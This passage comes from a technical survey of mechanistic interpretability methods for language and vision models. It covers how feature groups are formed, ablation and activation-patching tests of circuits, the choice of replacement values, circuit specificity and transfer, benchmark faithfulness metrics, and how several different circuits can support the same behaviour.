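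The method placed 60.2% of transcoder features in groups but only 21.6% of neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is because many neurons don't represent a clean concept. Some of the gap may have other causes. They included about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 features, and units further down a ranking are less likely to be relevant. Descriptions can also mislead, as with the addition neuron whose description was about years.

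### What the groups depend on

None of these methods finds groups that are simply there in the network. Each result depends on the data, on what the method treats as similar, and on something that sets the number of groups:

| Method | Data behind the groups | What counts as belonging together | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 factorization | One photograph | Being active at the same places | The researcher |
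| CODEC | 50,000 photographs | Contributing to the same images | The size of the dictionary |
| Rules of Birardi and Paulo | Four or five new prompts per graph | The same role and name | The thresholds and names |
| ADAG | A set of related prompts | Similar inputs and effects | The researcher |
| Descriptions | Five texts per feature | Similar descriptions | A language model |

A group that fits one set of prompts may not fit another. Birardi and Paulo point out that a feature in the "Texas" group may respond to several things and be there only because one of them matters for questions about capitals. The group's label would then be wrong as a general description of the feature, even though it is right for these questions.

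Labels can also make groups seem to have more control over the model's answers than they do. "Austin" was still the most likely answer when the "Dallas Texas" cluster was set to zero, so that cluster is not everything the model uses to get from the city to the state, although its label suggests it is. On the painting questions, the labelled groups redirected fewer than one answer in five. The problem may lie in the groups, the graph or the transcoder.

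An accurate label may not explain how a model computes its answer. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems. The groups were coherent, and their labels fitted them well enough for the judge to identify the right feature 87% of the time. Earlier work had found that language models add along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. But only 12 of the 1,885 groups had a label that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most labels described visible parts of the problem, such as "plus sign", or numbers the model might output, so a reader would not learn from them how the model adds.

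## Checking an explanation at the level at which it is stated

If an explanation attributes a behaviour to certain units, removing those units should weaken the behaviour, and keeping only them should preserve it. The test has to remove or keep exactly the units the explanation names. If a researcher removes a whole channel, the result supports a claim about the channel but doesn't show which of its neurons mattered.

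In an invented example, a network gives a photograph a score of 10 for "Labrador retriever". The floppy-ear channel is active at two positions, on the dog's ear (activation 5) and on a fold in a blanket (activation 2). The output is a weighted sum that is 0 when every unit is removed.

| Unit | Score after removing it | Score after keeping only it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole floppy-ear channel | 4 | 6 |
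| Its neuron on the dog's ear | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Its neuron on the blanket | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Removing a random channel lowers the score by only 0.2 on average, so the claim that this channel produced most of the score passes the test. The same claim about the neuron on the dog's ear fails. The channel is most active there, but removing that neuron lowers the score by only 0.5 points, because most of the evidence came from the blanket. In a second photograph without a blanket, removing the whole channel might also lower the score by only 0.5 points, so the channel-level claim needs testing on new photographs too.

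### A testing procedure

The same steps work for neurons, channels and blocks:

1. Write down the exact units, including positions or tokens if the claim depends on them, and choose the output measure and the replacement value.
2. Remove those units and measure the output. Then keep them and remove everything else.
3. Repeat both tests with random sets of the same size and kind.
4. Repeat everything on inputs that played no part in choosing the units.

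The random sets have to contain the same mix of unit types as the circuit because units differ greatly in size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gave each random set as many attention heads and as many MLP blocks as the circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of these components but up to 41% of a circuit. An unmatched random set would consist mostly of heads, and removing it would probably do too little damage for a fair comparison.

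They measure necessity as the extra damage from removing the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the whole model}}$$

If the model is right 90% of the time, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90 = 0.5.

A single random set of connections can be unusual, so it is better to compare the circuit with many. A circuit no better than a random set would beat all 100 of them only about once in a hundred tries. But even beating all 100 can be easy, because randomly chosen connections seldom form a complete route from the input to the output, and almost any working circuit will do better.

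### Zero, average and swapped activations

Replacing the same neurons' activations with different values can lead to opposite conclusions about those neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two possible answers. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons by the effect of setting them to zero, then tried other replacement values at the last token.

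| Replacement for the 12 neurons | Drop in the right answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | About 0% |
| Value from another capital question | About 0% |

The neurons' activations hardly change from question to question. Their typical size is 2.53, and they typically differ from their average by only 0.12. Setting them to zero removes a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, whereas replacing them with their values from another question leaves that signal in place. The zero test therefore supports the claim that the model needs these neurons to answer such questions, but not the claim that they carry the information that the answer is Paris.

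The group would have passed most of the usual checks. Setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect, while setting the selected group to zero also lowered the lead by 24% on ten new questions. The problem showed up only when the group's activations were replaced with those from other questions.

Replacing a value with zero can also mislead in the other direction, because later units may react to an unusual zero as a strong signal, as *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out. The average is a better replacement because it is the best general guess when the actual value is unknown. But an average over questions about capitals still contains whatever those questions share, so a report has to state which inputs were averaged.

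Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on another input removes information about the first input and adds information about the second. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. When the activations of 12 selected neurons were copied into this question from one about the main character, Simba scored higher than Scar. Across such questions, the intermediate answer overtook the right one in 10 of 11 cases in each of two models and 8 of 10 in a third, but never when random neurons were used.

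Copying the neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85 to 92% of the right answer's lead in the median case. Much of the effect is therefore general disruption, which weakens the evidence that the neurons carry the intermediate answer. Swapping in activations from an unrelated input is a useful control for any claim about what units represent.

The choice of replacement value also affects tests that keep a circuit and ablate the rest of the network. The best-known circuit for the task with the two names originally had a faithfulness of 87% when averages replaced the other activations. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test, swapped activations gave lower values than averages, and averaging over more prompts gave higher ones. Ablating connections instead of whole units raised the result substantially, in one version to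 a median well over 100%. The circuit was the same each time, so a faithfulness figure means little without the replacement value and whether the test ablated units or connections.

### Removing another task's circuit

A circuit can be more important than a random set of units and still not be specific to its task. To test for specificity, Li and Subramani removed each task's own circuit and also the circuits for other tasks. They studied six tasks, including addition, the task with the two names and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 prompts, they listed the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared on at least half of these lists. They then tested the circuit on 200 new prompts.

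| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's list that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were stable across prompts, but removing the circuit for science questions hurt addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition did. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. These blocks probably do general computation that every task needs.

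Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. They were specific to their tasks, but most of the neurons on any one prompt's list weren't in the circuit. Changing the length of the list didn't remove the contrast. The neuron circuit for the task with the two names was an exception. It wasn't specific to its task, because removing it didn't lower accuracy at all. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of learned features behaved much like neuron circuits, so they didn't solve the problem either.

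The main contrast remained when RelP replaced integrated gradients as the scoring method, with extra damage of 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons. But changing the method altered the component circuits more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap (shared units divided by distinct units) of only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients.

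### 75 circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), tests whether finding different units in two circuits means that the model does two different things. The prompts are varied only in how common their words are.

Each prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the sixth word. Four versions of the task each use words from a single band of frequency in the training data, from rare to very common. A fifth, control version mixes the bands in proportion to natural use. Makou and colleagues made three sets of prompts for each version and searched for a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gives 75 circuits.

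The units are connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The search replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a prompt without the repetition, and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. The resulting circuits contain from 2.8% of the connections in the largest model to 30.9% in the smallest.

The circuits did well on the standard tests. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy when everything else was replaced. Removing a circuit lowered accuracy to zero in 69 cases, and in the other six the model got at most one of 225 prompts right. Every circuit also beat 100 random sets with the same number of connections.

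Nevertheless, the circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands overlapped by 0.366 on average, but circuits for the same band, found with different prompts, overlapped by only 0.385. Most of the variation between circuits therefore comes from running the search again, not from word frequency. The gap between the two averages was small but statistically reliable in all five models.

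To test whether the band-specific connections help mainly with their own band, Makou and colleagues started with the core that all five versions share and added the connections found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the band itself. Connections that seem specific to rare words therefore help almost as much with common words.

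Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which include more of the other circuits' connections. This explanation is plausible, but it means one circuit can't always replace another without losing accuracy.

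They also discount the small advantage that band-specific connections have on their own band, because it disappears when zeros replace the swapped signals. This evidence is weak for the three largest models, because with zeros the added connections raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points on any band, leaving almost no benefit to compare. With averages, the advantage was larger in those models, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. The evidence from the 160-million-parameter model is better, because its added connections still raised accuracy by 12.7 points with zeros, and equally on all bands.

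A further check by Makou and colleagues supports the main conclusion. They copied the internal state at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To test a case with two mechanisms, they also trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The same circuit search then found circuits with an overlap of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect different mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

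A smaller study of subject-verb agreement had similar results. The added connections gave the other bands 94 to 99% of the benefit, but circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger.

### Keeping components or keeping connections

A test of a circuit made up of connections should keep only those connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. If a circuit includes one of an attention head's 50 outgoing connections, this looser test keeps all 50, so it tests a much larger circuit.

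Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the core that all five versions of the copying task share. In the largest model, the core alone reached about 12% accuracy. Including all outgoing connections of its components raised accuracy to about 97%, a gain of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gain was 22 points.

These figures apply to a deliberately incomplete circuit. The complete circuits in the largest model already reached about 88% accuracy with only their own connections, so the looser test could have raised their accuracy by at most 12 points. The looser test is most misleading when a circuit lacks important connections, because the test supplies them, and a researcher could then report the circuit as nearly perfect when it hardly works on its own.

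The looser result shows that those heads and blocks, with all their outputs, are enough for the task, but it doesn't show that the connections drawn in the circuit diagram are enough on their own.

### Token positions and other limits

The circuit search makes one decision per connection for all tokens. Two bands could therefore use the same connection at different places in the prompt, and the transfer tests would not detect the difference. To check this, Makou and colleagues computed a separate attribution score for each connection at each token.

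The cancellation of 7 to 13% mentioned earlier comes from these scores. Most of the attribution, 64 to 74%, was at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. For connections that two circuits shared, the attribution was spread over the tokens in similar patterns. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the similarity was 0.981 to 0.995 for circuits from the same band and 0.978 to 0.990 for circuits from different bands, a tiny but statistically reliable difference.

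The low cancellation may not carry over to other tasks. The original and altered prompts differ only in the five repeated words, so all earlier tokens have an attribution of exactly zero. Scores at only five tokens have less opportunity to cancel than scores in a prompt with differences throughout. Makou and colleagues also point out that this check uses attribution scores and doesn't replace a circuit search that makes separate decisions at each token.

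The study covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation in the input. It uses only three sets of prompts per condition, though the copying circuits alone took about 736 GPU-hours. The transfer test could have missed advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the components are whole heads and MLP blocks, two bands might still use different neurons or features inside the same block.

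### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits

Faithfulness usually rises with circuit size, so a comparison at one size may favour one method by accident. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests each method at ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the model's connections. It covers four language models and four kinds of task: the task with the two names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science.

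Each prompt has a fixed partner, which supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness uses the same formula as in Arora and colleagues' work on neurons, with the gap between the raw scores of the original answer and the partner prompt's answer as the measure. The benchmark then calculates two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

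Here $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that favour the right answer as strongly as possible. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the whole model, and its best value is 0.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues explain two weaknesses of CPR in their work on Matryoshka Attribution. First, faithfulness can rise far above 1, so a very high value at one circuit size can make up for failure at others. Second, large circuits dominate the area under the faithfulness curve. The step from 50% to 100% of the connections covers half of the area's width, while all circuits up to 1% cover less than a hundredth. Even a random ordering gets about 0.25, because its faithfulness has to rise from about 0 to 1 over that last step.

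They therefore propose a third measure, compactness:

$$\text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1} \sum_i (\log k_{i+1} - \log k_i)\, \frac{A(k_i) + A(k_{i+1})}{2}$$

$A(k)$ is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the original answer a higher score than the partner's answer. Because of the logarithms, going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. The next table compares three hypothetical methods, assuming that $A$ is 0 when faithfulness is 0 and 1 when faithfulness is at least 1.

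| Faithfulness by circuit size | CPR | CMD | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every size | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 up to 1%, then 1 from 2% | 0.985 | 0.014 | 0.62 |
| 0 up to 20%, 3 at 50%, 1 at 100% | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.17 |

The second method needs circuits 20 times as large as the first, but CPR and CMD hardly reflect this difference. The third method has the best CPR, although its circuits fail completely at sizes up to 20% of the model. CMD penalizes its exaggerated faithfulness, and compactness penalizes the large circuits it needs. Compactness also has a weakness, since a circuit that scores the right answer barely above the wrong one counts as much as a circuit that scores it far above.

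All three measures test only what happens when the circuit is kept, so a claim that the model depends on these units still needs the removal test.

The benchmark also compares units of different sizes. It counts a whole head or block as all of its outgoing connections, and one coordinate of a block's output as the corresponding fraction of them. Circuits made of whole components therefore can't be very small and tend to score poorly. Their scores depend on this way of counting as well as on the quality of the method.

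One extra test uses a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. A score of 1 means a method ranks all the circuit's connections above the others, and 0.5 is chance. The best method, a version of integrated gradients, scored 0.81. Patching every connection separately scored only 0.28, even though it measures each effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, and they note that separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections are removed together.

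In the original comparison, integrated gradients applied to connections did best overall. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. Matryoshka Attribution led the public ranking in September 2026 with a CPR of 5.6. CPR is roughly the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, so on average its circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the whole model does. That is impressive if the aim is to find units that support an answer, but the circuits don't closely match the model's behaviour.

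A second part of the benchmark tests claims about what units represent, such as the claim that certain coordinates store whether an addition carries a one. The test runs the model on 17 + 25, which carries a one, and replaces those coordinates with their values from a run on 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In these tests, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own coordinates.

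### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a neuron-level circuit that passes every test may be one of many. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The argument relies on the number of possible subsets. Suppose 20 neurons each contribute between 0 and 1 to an output. They have about a million subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 20. Rounded to the nearest thousandth, these totals can take only about 20,000 values, so on average more than 50 subsets share each value. Subsets with slightly different totals also give the same prediction if the model's preferred answer has a clear lead.

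Yavuz tested this by trying all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that produced the intermediate answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each had this effect for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B.

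Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose that threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. The pattern is plausible, though, because many different small changes can reverse a narrow lead. The subsets come only from the 12 selected neurons, and the rest of the model may contain others. Oskin's repeated searches often found different sufficient sets for one prediction, which also suggests that other subsets may exist.

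A researcher can look for stable units by repeating the search and keeping those that recur, but requiring them to recur every time can be too strict. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, the connections that appeared in all five versions of the task recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those that appeared in at least three recovered nearly all of it. If either of two interchangeable connections is enough, different searches may keep different ones, and keeping only the connections found in every search would then drop both.

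Refining a coarse circuit into a finer one also requires a new test. In *CircuitKIT*, the pruning and fine-tuning tools act on individual neurons and head channels, so a score for a whole block has to be translated before they can use it. If an MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B passes a removal test, any of its 14,336 neurons might be responsible. Someone who wants to edit only the relevant neurons has to score each one separately, then test the selected set by removing exactly those neurons.

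To test whether a neuron circuit is the only one, a researcher can exclude its neurons and search again. If the second search finds another circuit that passes, the first isn't unique. If it finds none, there may still be an alternative that shares some neurons with the first, so the researcher should also try excluding one neuron at a time.
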